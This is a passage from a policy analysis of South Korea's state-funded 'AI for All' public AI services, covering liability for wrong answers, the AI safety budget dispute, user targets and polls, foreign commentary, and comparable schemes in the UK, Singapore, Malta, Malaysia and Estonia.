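Even with a clear defendant, compensation could be hard to get. Suppose the AI wrongly tells the widow in January that she does not qualify for the pension, and she learns in July that she does. If the pension were 300,000 won a month and the state did not backdate it, she would have lost 1.8 million won, a sum few people would go to court over. If she did sue, she would have to prove what the AI had told her, that the company was at fault and that she had relied on the answer. The company might reply that she had given the wrong amount for her savings.

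In a written answer to Kim's office, the ministry promised to reduce this burden of proof, 서 reported on 6 November. It plans to agree terms of use with the companies, under which they would be responsible for receiving complaints, investigating the harm and dealing with compensation. It is also considering whether to let users see or obtain records of their use as evidence.

Access to records would help a great deal, especially for people who use the telephone and have no written copy of the conversation. Kim wants access to be a firm right rather than a recommendation, and is willing to consider changing the law. That seems justified, because otherwise the company investigating a complaint would also control the main evidence against itself.

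But keeping conversations as evidence means more sensitive data can leak. A company that deletes the widow's conversation after a month protects her privacy but also destroys her proof. Companies could let users save a copy of a conversation before deleting it.

### The dispute over safety spending

On 6 October, Lee Ju-hee, a member of parliament for the governing Democratic Party, criticised the ministry for planning to spend 224 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure as on safety and trust. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the figures came from the ministry's proposed AI budget for 2027. The budget would give 6.149 trillion won to model development, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won to safety tests, red teams, action against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments.

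These figures cover all of the ministry's AI work. No separate safety budget for AI for All appears to be public, so the ratio cannot show how much the three consortia will spend to protect users. The ministry's whole safety category is about a ninth the size of the 250 billion won it proposed for AI for All.

The gap also depends heavily on what each category includes. The ministry's plan to buy Vera Rubin chips for 3.85 trillion won presumably accounts for more than half of the performance budget. The safety category excludes AI security, which protects systems against hackers. Safety and security together make up about 2.5% of the ministry's AI budget, according to 정 (2026), in *[데스크칼럼] 한쪽으로 치우친 과기정통부의 추*.

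| Budget compared | Won spent on performance and infrastructure for each won spent on safety |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 36 |
| 2026, calculated from the reported growth rates | About 141 |
| 2027 proposal | 224 |
| 2027 proposal without the Vera Rubin chips | About 84 |
| 2027 proposal, counting security as safety | About 26 |

Chips are expensive, and a good safety team does not need as much money as the hardware. The ratio is therefore little help in judging whether 27.4 billion won is enough. The trend is more worrying. In 2027, the first full year of a service that is supposed to make bookings and payments for millions of people, spending on performance and infrastructure would rise by 116% and spending on safety by 36%. Even without the new chips, the gap would be more than twice as wide as in 2024.

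After Lee Ju-hee's criticism, the ministry said it would announce safety measures in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Bae had said in September that South Korea should boldly accelerate AI research and use but needed working brakes. In his column, 정 complains that the ministry's spending does not match these words.

Lee Ju-hee also pointed out on the same day that the government's 2027 budget proposal included no money to run a new centre at KISA that deals with security weaknesses. The ministry had requested the money. Bae said other needs had taken priority and promised to seek the money with parliament's help, as 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"*, reported. It is unclear whether the final budget includes any money for the centre.

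## The closed beta and the contest with ChatGPT for users

Most of the people AI for All hopes to attract already use a chatbot. TechRadar reports that an estimated 23.45 million people in South Korea use ChatGPT at least once a month, compared with 8.45 million for Google's Gemini and 2.41 million for Anthropic's Claude.

TechRadar gives no date or method for these estimates. The ChatGPT number is close to the nearly 23 million that Wiseapp-Retail counted in February, so it may also be a count of app users, which would miss people who open ChatGPT only in a web browser.

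The three estimates total 34.3 million, far more than the roughly 23 million people who use generative AI by the government's count. Many people must therefore use more than one service, which helps a new service. Someone could, for example, keep using ChatGPT for work and ask Kakao's Toktok Baksa about childcare benefits.

*"챗GPT·제미나이에 익숙한데"… 인지도·품질 신뢰에 달렸다* (윤, 2026) reports a more recent poll, from 30 September, in which the research company Opensurvey asked 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 about their use of AI. Some 88% had used generative AI in the previous three months, and 35% used it almost every day. Among the recent users, 85% had used ChatGPT, 78% Gemini and 25% Claude. Far fewer had used Korean services, with 7.2% for Kakao's Kanana, 6.7% for SK Telecom's A.dot and 5% for Wrtn.

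Differences in method and timing may explain why the poll's figure was 88% when Wiseapp-Retail found that only about half the population used generative AI apps. The poll left out children and everyone over 59, counted use over three months instead of one, and took place seven months later. It also drew on a survey panel, whose members are probably more comfortable online than most people.

Gemini comes close to ChatGPT in the poll but has little more than a third as many monthly users in TechRadar's figures. This is probably partly because the poll measured how many people had ever tried each service, and many people who try a chatbot do not come back.

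### How many people pay

Estimates of how many Koreans pay for AI range from about 9% of users to 42% of adults surveyed. The figures measure different things.

| Source | People covered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Han, July 2026 | All generative AI users, about 23 million | Paying subscribers | About 2 million, or 9% |
| 안 and 최, October 2026 | 802 adults from an online panel | People who said they now pay for AI | 42% |
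| 윤, September 2026 poll | 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 | Willingness to pay extra for advanced functions in AI for All | 24.7% |

윤 (2026), in *국민 70% "모두의 AI, 무료라면 써볼 것"*, reports that about one person in four would pay for advanced functions. This figure does not show how many people pay for AI today.

The 42% does describe current payment, and comes from a survey on 16 and 17 October. *소비자 64% "생성형 AI, 답변 부정확"⋯결제는 '月 2만원 미만' 최다* (안 and 최, 2026) reported that almost half of those who paid spent less than 20,000 won a month. If 42% of the country's 23 million users paid, nearly 10 million people would be paying, about five times the government's number. The survey polled panel members through an app, so it probably over-represented keen users. Some respondents may also have counted subscriptions paid for by an employer or relative.

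The government's figure could be too low if it leaves out company subscriptions, and Kim and Han do not say how officials arrived at it. Still, 2 million is the more plausible of the two figures for the whole population. The programme's main competitor is therefore the free version of ChatGPT, so being free will not be enough to set AI for All apart.

### What the closed beta tested

The closed beta began on 16 October after a short delay, and almost no evidence from it is public. Neither the ministry nor the companies appear to have published the number of testers, the faults they found or the share of tasks the services completed. There also seems to be no public independent hands-on review.

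According to 송, the test was still limited to insiders on 1 December, and there is no sign that the companies opened it to ordinary users in November. Nobody has said how the companies and public bodies chose the testers, or whether any were older people or new to AI.

The companies' plans from late September give some idea of what the testers saw. *국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선* (김, 2026) reports that SK Telecom planned to begin with a chatbot linked to search, and Kakao with a basic chatbot. KT planned to test Ieum Inside, its button on partners' websites, but did not say which functions it would include. Agents would come later.

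In *SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"* (서, 2026), SK Telecom's Kim Ji-hoon said the company wanted to learn whether people were satisfied with its answers to a few important kinds of question. That is a sensible place to start, but it means the agents, which are supposed to set AI for All apart from ChatGPT, may have had the least testing. However, the companies could have added them to the beta in November without announcing it.

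Testing with insiders works well for finding crashes and obvious mistakes, but it is a poor guide to whether the public will like a service. A KT engineer knows how to phrase a request and which functions are unfinished. A 75-year-old who rings SK Telecom's number may speak in dialect with the television on, change her mind halfway through and hang up at the first misunderstanding. Staff also have a reason to keep using a service that annoys them, because testing it is part of their job.

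Most of the public praise has come from Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister. His praise grew from "better than expected" on 25 November to the 90% claim on 1 December. A day later he said the services would match the quality of global companies' services, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). He published no test results to support any of these claims. His opinion is not independent evidence of quality, because his ministry runs the programme and he told the companies in September that the government was determined to make it succeed.

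### What the user targets require

Each consortium aims to have 5 million monthly active users by December, as Han and Shin reported in September. Kakao wants 10 million by the end of 2027.

The three targets for December add up to 15 million users, equivalent to about 64% of ChatGPT's estimated monthly users. The total could represent fewer than 15 million people, because someone who uses two services counts once for each. If 10 million people tried AI for All and half of them used two of the services, all three companies could meet their targets. The companies could also report 15 million users between them if the same 5 million people used all three services.

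With a launch on 15 December, each service would need an average of about 294,000 new users a day to reach 5 million in the 17 days through 31 December. A person counts as a user after using the service once, which makes the target easier to reach. Kakao needs about one in ten of KakaoTalk's 49 million users to open a chat with Toktok Baksa before the new year, and its 2027 target would require one in five.

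SK Telecom also starts with a large audience. It had about 22.5 million mobile lines in June and says 10 million people use A.dot every month, 서 reported. Moving half of A.dot's users to A.dot All would meet the target, though it would bring few new people to AI. At the July briefing, officials said operators had to launch a separate AI for All service, not just add functions to an existing platform, but could link the two, according to 안. The final count will therefore depend on who qualifies as a user of the new service.

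The ministry does not appear to have published a definition of a user. It is unclear whether a shopper who presses KT's button on the price-comparison site Danawa counts as a user of Ieum Cube. Someone who phones SK Telecom's agent and later opens the app could be counted twice if the company does not link the two visits.

*SKT '모두의AI' 기대감 높다...가입자 10명 중 8명 "이용 의향"* (홍, 2026) reports that 84.6% of the 1,064 subscribers in SK Telecom's own survey would use AI for All. But only 24.3% actively wanted to, while 60.3% would if they had the chance. If 24.3% of all SK Telecom lines belonged to equally eager people, that would be about 5.5 million lines, just enough for the target if nearly all of those people used the service in the first 17 days. However, some people have several lines, and customers who answer a survey from their phone company are probably more interested than the rest.

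The two surveys also differ widely on how well people know the programme. In SK Telecom's survey, 80% had heard of it and 27% said they knew the details. In Opensurvey's, 53% had heard of it and only 10% knew what it involved. SK Telecom published its results eight weeks after the other poll, so publicity in between could explain some of the gap. Opensurvey's is the better guide because it did not limit its sample to one operator's customers, but it also left out everyone over 59.

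The December usage figure will matter less than those for January and February. Almost everyone who uses the services in December will be new to them, and many will have come because the launch was in the news. The companies still have good reason to want a high figure, because the ministry may start moving GPUs towards the busier services in March. They could raise it with prize draws or free gifts, so it would be weak evidence that people found the AI useful.

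### Why people might switch

The simplest reason is convenience, since people can use KakaoTalk or an ordinary phone instead of a new app. SK Telecom's number is meant to work for other operators' customers too. In the October survey, 30% of respondents complained that AI services were complicated to use and 51% about the cost. The respondents already used an app to answer surveys, so the share who find AI complicated is probably higher in the rest of the population.

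Access to Korean public services is a stronger attraction, since a foreign chatbot cannot easily file an application with a Korean government office. Opensurvey's respondents most wanted help with finding information and using public services. In SK Telecom's survey, people in their fifties had relatively high hopes for help with official business, while teenagers were more interested in shopping, entertainment and travel. This suggests the public-service agent could win over older users even if younger ones stay with ChatGPT.

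Kim Ji-hoon of SK Telecom said the company did not want to compete with global firms on the same terms and would concentrate on what Koreans found lacking in the services they already used.

That seems a better plan than trying to beat ChatGPT at writing essays, but it depends on functions that the companies have mostly not promised for 15 December. Until the agents can do more, many people will judge AI for All as a chatbot.

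### Why they might stay with ChatGPT

ChatGPT users have little reason to switch to a service that is only as good. In the September poll, 40% expected AI for All to be about as good as foreign AI, 37% expected it to be worse and 15% expected it to be better. Opensurvey ran the poll before the public could try the services, so the answers reflect the reputation of Korean AI more than the products themselves. Expectations could rise or fall once people use them.

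In the October survey, 59% of people said accuracy was the most important factor in choosing an AI service, and inaccurate answers were the most common complaint, at 64%. A more reliable Korean service could attract these dissatisfied users. But the Korean models generally trail the foreign ones, so accuracy may be the Korean companies' weakest point.

Existing Korean services also have a discouraging record. Kakao and SK Telecom already had huge customer bases when they launched Kanana and A.dot, yet only about 60 of the poll's 877 recent AI users had tried each one. SK Telecom's claim of 10 million monthly users for A.dot is hard to reconcile with the poll, unless many people use it for everyday phone functions and do not think of it as generative AI. Either way, easy access has not been enough to make these chatbots serious rivals to ChatGPT.

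People who pay for foreign AI will be harder still to attract. Bae said in July that persuading them to switch would take "even better" services, The Express Tribune reported. In September he similarly warned that AI for All would fail without a clear difference from foreign services, but by December he was arguing that a free service needed only to come close to the paid versions. That may be enough for someone who pays 20,000 won a month and mostly asks simple questions, but it is less likely to be enough for a programmer whose subscription saves hours of work.

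In the September poll, 71.7% of respondents still said they would use AI for All, according to 김. The service is free and saying yes committed them to nothing, so the result is better evidence of curiosity than of demand. One respondent hoped the service would be of real help and not exist in name only.

### How to measure real uptake

AI for All has no public usage data yet because its services have not opened. After the launch, the most useful figures would cover repeat use, completed tasks and first-time AI users.

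Kim Ji-hoon said there were many ways to get someone to try a service once, but that bringing them back within a week was much harder. Suppose one service attracts 5 million people in December and 600,000 of them still use it every week in March, while another attracts 2 million and keeps 1 million. The second would be doing more for its users, even though the first would get more press coverage in January. The companies could show how well they keep users by publishing the share of December's new users who returned after one week, one month and three months.

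They should also report completed tasks. In the August column that 안 summarised, SK Telecom's Yoo Kyung-sang wanted AI for All judged by finished tasks rather than the number of conversations, which can rise when a service works badly because people have to ask again.

Completion needs a careful definition. If people ask an agent for 1,000 restaurant bookings and it makes 700, but 50 are for the wrong day, the company could report 700 successes when only 650 people got what they wanted. It could also raise its success rate by refusing difficult requests. A fair report would give the number of requests, the number completed correctly and the number a person had to finish or fix. For benefit applications, the best evidence would come from the public office, which can confirm whether it received a valid application and paid the money.

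Neither kind of figure would show whether AI for All had narrowed the gap in access to AI. If all 5 million users of a service already had ChatGPT, the company would meet its target without bringing AI to anyone new. The ministry would need to know how many users were new to generative AI, and how many of those were older or had low incomes. The companies could ask new users about their age and experience, but they should not collect everyone's income just to produce a statistic. An anonymous survey could measure income instead.

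Opensurvey's survey included no one over 59, and an online panel reveals little about people who rarely go online. A telephone or in-person survey, with one round before the launch and another some months later, would show whether AI use had grown faster among pensioners and poorer households than among everyone else. The ministry has nine days left to carry out the first round.

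## What foreign commentators and governments have said

Most of the substantial foreign coverage of AI for All appeared between July and September 2026, before the closed beta began. Commentators were judging a plan, because nobody outside the project could try the services.

The claim that other governments are watching the programme comes from the headline of an early September TechRadar article, which quoted Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI sells testing and threat detection for AI services. Kairinos predicted that other governments "will be watching" because most of them would face the same choice within a few years, but he named none that was already watching. His company could gain customers if more states offered AI to the public.

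The same headline wrongly said South Korea had started testing free AI for the public. The closed beta did not begin until October.

### TechRadar's argument against a state-funded ChatGPT

Eric Hal Schwartz, a freelance technology writer, wants more people to have access to AI but doubts that a state should pay for a general-purpose chatbot. He argues that AI models improve so fast that a service can look good at launch and dated soon afterwards. Taxpayers would have to fund it indefinitely to keep it competitive with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

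John Park of the start-up AGI, Inc. told TechRadar much the same. He would add AI to services people already use, such as government call centres, tax help and appointment booking, so that its cost became part of running them, like that of a website. Schwartz calls this idea the "real blueprint". His example is an AI that identifies which parental benefit someone qualifies for, finds the form and explains the confusing parts.

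Schwartz calls the programme as a whole "a very expensive live experiment rather than a blueprint". He advises other governments to copy the principle of access before they copy the product. But he does not rule out success. He says it would give other countries a template for making AI a basic digital service, and he thinks they could learn just as much from a failure. Three months before the services were due to open, Park was more positive and called South Korea "a successful example" of how a country can increase AI use and help local firms.

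### Korea's case for access and independence

The race Schwartz describes is real, but most of the spending on it comes from the budget for developing Korean models, which is separate from AI for All and much larger. If the government ended the free chatbot, it would save the rent on the chips that run it and would still be in the race.

The free services give the state another reason to keep competing with foreign AI developers. If the Korean models did not improve for two years, many users would probably switch to the free version of ChatGPT. Minister Bae adds to the pressure by comparing the services with paid foreign ones, because a service that is meant to reach 90% of a rival's performance has to improve whenever the rival does. A service that only has to explain a childcare allowance or tidy up a letter can reach a good standard and stay there at much lower cost.

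Schwartz's alternative is also closer to AI for All than it first appears. Park expects search, translation, summaries, form filling and help with public services to become free or almost free, and Schwartz wants governments to guarantee a baseline of useful functions. The functions Park lists make up most of what a general-purpose chatbot does. An assistant for benefits must also understand whatever people type, so the state has to obtain a capable general model to run it.

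Korea's case for independence is strongest for the public-service AI that Schwartz prefers. If a foreign company withdrew its chatbot, a student might have to finish an essay without help, but people could miss payments if a benefits office had replaced half its telephone staff with an agent built on that company's model. AI for All offers some protection from such foreign decisions, but the services still depend on Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia stopped selling to South Korea, the installed chips would keep working, but the operators would struggle to add capacity.

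President Lee gave a further reason for independence at the Cabinet meeting on 1 December. He said South Korea was developing public AI to protect national security and prevent leaks of national data, and cited a breach involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). Using Korean companies should make it easier for Korean regulators to control what happens to the data, but it does not protect the data from theft. KT is still dealing with its own security breach.

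The government's case for access is harder to reconcile with its budget plans. On 21 July, Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, said that AI should be a basic right and not a luxury (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). In a Facebook post the same day, he in effect answered the fear of endless spending by saying that the state would carry the risk at the start and step back once the market could sustain itself (최, 2026, *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*). According to AFP's report in The Express Tribune, Kim expects free services to bring people to Korean platforms, where demand and data will build up and the market will then grow on its own. The programme runs through 2030, according to Stan.

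A subsidy meant to start a market can end, but a right should last whether or not companies find it profitable to provide. If the state withdrew after 2030 and the operators began charging 5,000 won a month, Kim's plan for the market would have worked, but people who could not afford the fee would have lost what Kim called a basic right.

Some Korean critics agree with Schwartz that the state should do less. An opinion article in Korea JoongAng Daily suggests helping people get access to existing commercial AI tools. Vulnerable groups and public-service applications would get special support, while ordinary users would choose among competing private services. This could widen access without a national chatbot, and the planned AI subscriptions for university students are similar. But the most popular tools in South Korea are American, so this approach would do little to reduce the country's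 dependence on foreign AI.

Schwartz's argument works well against a state that tries to keep up with the best paid AI models, but it is much weaker against a modest free service meant mainly to help people with everyday tasks and deal with public offices.

### The Korea Economic Institute's view

Haggard, a senior visiting fellow at the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, is more enthusiastic. The institute's September article calls AI for All Seoul's most ambitious industrial policy bet in a generation and likens it to earlier presidents' bets on shipbuilding, chips and cars. Haggard's assessment covers the free chatbot as well as the effort to build Korean models and a growth industry in AI software and robotics alongside the country's memory chips.

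Haggard also predicted that South Korea would "almost certainly" deliver the chatbot on time, because President Lee had staked his term on it. That looks right so far. Haggard's prediction that every resident would have the public-service agent by the end of the year is less certain, because the first version will probably be very limited.

The article's most useful distinction is between access and benefit. A government can provide access by choosing operators, supplying GPUs and opening a service, but whether people benefit depends on how AI affects their work and on the decisions other people make with it. For example, a job seeker might use Toktok Baksa to write a better application, and an employer's AI might still reject it unfairly. Free access to a chatbot would not give the applicant an explanation or a remedy.

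For this reason Haggard worries that South Korea cannot yet evaluate how AI affects hiring, credit and public services. That job currently falls to the AI Safety Institute, which also represents the country in an international network of such institutes, leads a consortium of about two dozen companies and academic bodies, and runs a task force on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These duties are important, but they would not show whether, for example, an AI agent gives worse pension advice to people who speak in dialect.

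The government's budget proposal doubled the money for developing AI safety technology to 15.2 billion won, about 0.16% of the ministry's AI budget. This figure appears to cover less than the 27.4 billion won for safety that Lee Ju-hee criticised in October. Parliament had not yet voted on the proposal when Haggard wrote. On 2 December it set the ministry's total budget at 29.729 trillion won, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*, but it is unclear whether the amount for safety technology changed.

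Haggard proposes that South Korea work more closely with American safety institutes and set up a research centre to study economic disruption, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and other risks. Ideally, Korean companies would fund the centre, with help from American companies and non-profits. Private money would make the centre easier to set up, but if it depended on SK Telecom, KT or Kakao, it would be badly placed to criticise their AI agents.

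The institute discloses that it distributes the article on behalf of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, a South Korean state research body. Haggard adds that the views are the author's alone. The link is a reason to discount the praise somewhat, but it makes the criticism more credible, since a writer who only wanted to promote the programme could have left out the weak evaluation.

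### What the rest of the foreign press praised and doubted

The Wall Street Journal called AI for All the first major state-led effort to treat generative AI as a public utility, Han (2026) reports in *Can AI be a public utility?*, a Korea Times survey of foreign reaction. PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* (2026) had already likened the programme to the country's provision of broadband and public education. Luis Felipe Gutman, a venture capital investor whom Han quotes, compared it to water and electricity.

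The comparison to a utility fits the programme's ambition but not its pricing. Households pay for water and electricity by usage, and South Koreans buy broadband from private companies. AI for All is supposed to be free however much people use it, which makes it more like a public library. President Lee's idea of charging a subscription and refunding it would make it a little more like a utility.

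Access drew the warmest praise. Gutman called the gap between people who can and cannot afford AI one of the decade's defining inequalities. In *South Korea Made Generative AI a Citizen's Right*, written for the Indian site Sify, Bordoloi (2026) said South Korea was treating AI as a basic right while the rest of the world treated it as a luxury. Kim Yong-beom had drawn the same contrast in July.

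The need for free access may be smaller than the praise implies. TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's report, cites a South Korean government survey in which about a quarter of people paid for AI. That would be nearly 13 million residents, more than six times the government's other estimate of 2 million subscribers. If the survey is right, far more people can already afford good AI than the ministry assumes. The estimate of 2 million still seems more plausible, for the same reasons that the 42% in October's online survey seems too high.

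Most doubts about access concerned cost. Han reported that a Reddit post on the plan received more than 13,000 upvotes, and that users asked whether unlimited access could last and what it would mean for computing costs and privacy. The votes show interest in the idea but are little evidence of support for it. TechSpot noted in late August that the ministry had not disclosed a total cost or set a target for adoption. Both points became partly out of date in September, when the ministry proposed its 2027 budget and the consortia announced their user targets.

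AFP's July report in The Express Tribune focused mainly on independence. It linked the programme to a wider concern about "AI sovereignty", with countries wanting models that serve their own security, privacy and business interests. Pranab Baruah, an AI policy specialist in Han's survey, pointed to the quotas for Korean models and called the programme "essentially an industrial policy". Baruah also described South Korea as Asia's most interesting AI story, especially for how widely people use the technology.

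PYMNTS misreported the quotas when it wrote that each operator had to send at least half of all queries to its own certified model. The ministry had told bidders that they did not need a model of their own. A foreign government that copied PYMNTS's version of the rule would shut out every company that had not built a model.

Foreign coverage was most specific about **public services**. TechSpot reported that residents would be able to book doctors' appointments, search for flats and get help with tax, while small businesses could check whether they qualified for government support. According to AsiaOne, Reuters added in December that the services would detect users' locations and offer relevant help. Location data could help someone find the nearest open clinic, but the operator would have to protect this additional personal information.

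Few of these writers distinguished the features that would work at launch from those the companies hoped to add later, so readers abroad could easily expect a finished agent in December. The doubts were mostly about reliability. TechSpot wrote that success would depend on whether people could trust the systems with routine tasks. Han quotes a post by Saurabh Aggarwal, a data scientist at the software company Autodesk, who said that access was the easy part and that infrastructure and guardrails would matter just as much.

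### How Seoul promotes the programme abroad

South Korea has encouraged the idea that it could be a model. In *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, President Lee (2026) presented the country's plans to Korean and foreign business leaders on 24 July, 11 days after the ministry opened the call for AI for All. AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026), another Reuters report, described the event as part of Seoul's effort to become a global AI powerhouse. According to 송 (2026), in *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령 "韓, 대체 불가 AI 공급망 핵심국가로 도약"*, Lee said in his closing remarks that South Korea had spent years catching up with advanced countries and now wanted to walk a step ahead and become an example for all.

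The declaration presents AI for All mainly as a market. The programme appears in a passage on using AI faster than any other country, where Lee promised to involve all 50 million citizens and build "the world's most dynamic AI market". He described it as a new source of demand for the global AI industry and invited companies to bring their technology and investment to Korea. The pitch suited an audience that included the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At home, however, the government presents the programme as a way to rely less on foreign AI, including chatbots made by OpenAI and Anthropic.

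Chips were a much larger part of the summit. Haggard reports that the presidential office announced supply and production partnerships between American and Korean firms worth $950 billion over five years. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, writing for the Asia Society, also focused on how Seoul was using its industrial strengths and governance experience to promote its AI industry abroad.

Lee said South Korea would help other countries develop AI tools suited to their own languages, cultures and industries, and was working with international organisations on a "Global AI Hub". He also wanted other countries to adopt the idea of an "AI Universal Basic Society", in which everyone shares in the benefits of AI. None of this commits South Korea to helping another government build its own version of AI for All. Within South Korea, The Korea Times supported the ambition in an editorial, *Korea's ambitious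 AI vision* (2026), but asked for a detailed blueprint.

Lee used "AI for All" as a diplomatic slogan well before the programme existed. In September 2025 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the vision would become the international community's "new normal", according to The Asia Business Daily's *'UN General Assembly Speech' President Lee*. He repeated the phrase later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which South Korea chaired, The Asia Business Daily reported. In June 2026, as a guest at the G7 summit in France, he proposed a "Global AI Basic Society" and asked richer countries to help keep technology gaps from becoming development gaps, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Attends G7, Calls for All Nations to Share AI Benefits* (2026).

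South Korea's largest international platform will be the G20, whose members confirmed it as the 2028 president at their Johannesburg summit in November 2025. Lee made three proposals at that summit, one of them for an AI-based society, according to The Asia Business Daily. Haggard thinks a strong research centre would support South Korea's claim to leadership during the presidency. The government does not appear to have published a plan to put AI for All on the G20's agenda.

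### Whether any government has followed

No foreign government appears to have said publicly that it has studied AI for All or intends to copy it. Han's survey was headlined "World watches Korea's bold experiment", but the watchers it named were news outlets, an investor, a policy specialist, a data scientist and Reddit users.

The closest thing to official support came from APEC, which agreed to the "Global AI Basic Society" initiative at its 2025 summit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *After Meeting with Korean Community*. APEC did not endorse AI for All itself, since its members backed a general aim about eight months before the science ministry asked companies to bid for the programme. An international organisation may have discussed the free services in a report the press did not cover, and officials in other countries may be following them privately.

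A foreign official trying to assess the programme today can read the rules and the proposed budget but will find no published test results or public usage figures, so the silence is not a judgement on the programme either. If the G20 leaders meet late in 2028, the services will have been open for almost two years, and South Korea could show them how many people still use the agents and what each completed application costs, provided the ministry has collected the numbers.

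## What other governments offer and which parts could be copied

Several governments already provide AI to the public, but they do it differently from South Korea. The United Kingdom and Singapore run assistants that answer questions about public services. Malta, Estonia and a few others give people access to chatbots made by foreign companies, mostly American.

### Assistants for government information

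GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, opened it to users of the government's mobile app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May, according to its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, answers questions using pages from the GOV.UK website. If someone asks how to get a tax reference number, for example, it searches about 700,000 short passages from the site for those closest in meaning to the question. A language model writes an answer from these passages, and a model then checks the answer for poor quality or advice the service should not give. The user sees the answer with links to the original pages. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets officials correct an answer by correcting a web page, without retraining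 a model. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from the UK's technology department, describes these steps for an October 2025 pilot, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on Amazon's servers. The service still used an Anthropic model in March 2026, according to the official user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025).

GOV.UK Chat is deliberately limited in scope. It can explain how the State Pension works, but it cannot claim it for the user or write a letter to a landlord. It also rejects any question if it detects a phone number, email address or card number in it.

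In the seven weeks before the official launch, just over 7,800 people asked the GOV.UK app's assistant roughly 15,000 questions, or about two each. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May, so little more than 1% of them had tried the assistant. That share is a poor guide to demand because the Government Digital Service (GDS) had not yet told people about the assistant. Two earlier pilots drew more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026). GDS does not appear to have published an exact count since the launch, or the cost of the service.

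Singapore has many assistants instead of one. More than 60 public agencies run over 100 chatbots on a shared platform called VICA, and about four-fifths of them serve the public, according to *Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant (VICA)* by GovTech, the government's technology agency. An agency can let generative AI write most answers but use its own approved wording for answers such as passport fees. The chatbots receive more than 800,000 queries a month on average, though GovTech gives no date for this figure. It does not appear to have published the cost or named the company that supplies the model.

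GOV.UK Chat initially received about 9,000 questions a month, though the UK has more than ten times Singapore's population. The comparison is unfair because the UK trial had not been advertised and VICA's total includes questions from civil servants. VICA's figure is still the better guide to how much use an established service might get.

### Access bought from foreign companies

Malta's scheme has the same English name as South Korea's. Any citizen or resident with an active national electronic identity account can join, according to the government's page *AI for All*. Participants take a free online course of about two hours and then choose a year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot, according to BusinessNow.mt's *15,839 complete ‘AI for Everyone’ programme since its launch*.

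That article's total covered the first seven weeks. By early November, about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Malta has about 540,000 people, so roughly 6% of the population had earned a subscription in under six months. The number who use it every week is unknown.

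Malta has not disclosed what its agreement with OpenAI costs. Economy minister Silvio Schembri refused to publish the agreement, calling it commercially sensitive, but offered to show it to an opposition member of parliament in confidence. ChatGPT Plus normally costs $20 a month, according to The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026). At that price, 32,000 subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million a year, though a government would presumably negotiate a discount.

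In GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*, Kenneth Brincat, who heads Malta's digital innovation authority, called the subscription a "carrot" to get people through the course. He said the government had not decided whether to fund a second year. If it does not, people who have grown used to ChatGPT will have to pay for it or go back to the free version. OpenAI would benefit if many of them paid.

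Singapore offers a shorter subscription alongside VICA. Since 16 September, citizens aged 18 and over who attend one of more than 200 approved AI courses can claim six months of a paid tool. The choices include ChatGPT Plus, Google AI Pro and a pass from the telecom company Singtel that covers six tools (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*). Each person can claim only one subscription, however many courses they attend (Singapore Budget, *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage*). No figures for cost or uptake appear to be public yet.

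In July, Malaysia offered free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). Abd. Halim (2026) reported in *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda* that the government promised 100,000 more in October after a strong response.

Estonia's AI Leap programme gives AI to schools. It began with about 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers at all 154 upper secondary schools, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The pupils' app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, which the education ministry and its partners have adapted for Estonian schools, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Pupils got access in late January 2026, after parliament changed the law. Fintech Baltic reported that, according to the education minister's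 comments to Politico, about half of them were using it by May. The programme expanded to vocational schools this school year, according to Eurydice's *AI Leap Initiative*.

The only cost figure for AI Leap comes from a secondary summary. *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* gives a budget of €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026. Divided among the first 24,900 pupils and teachers, €6 million is about €240 each. The true cost per person is probably lower, since more pupils joined in September, and the money may also cover teacher training.

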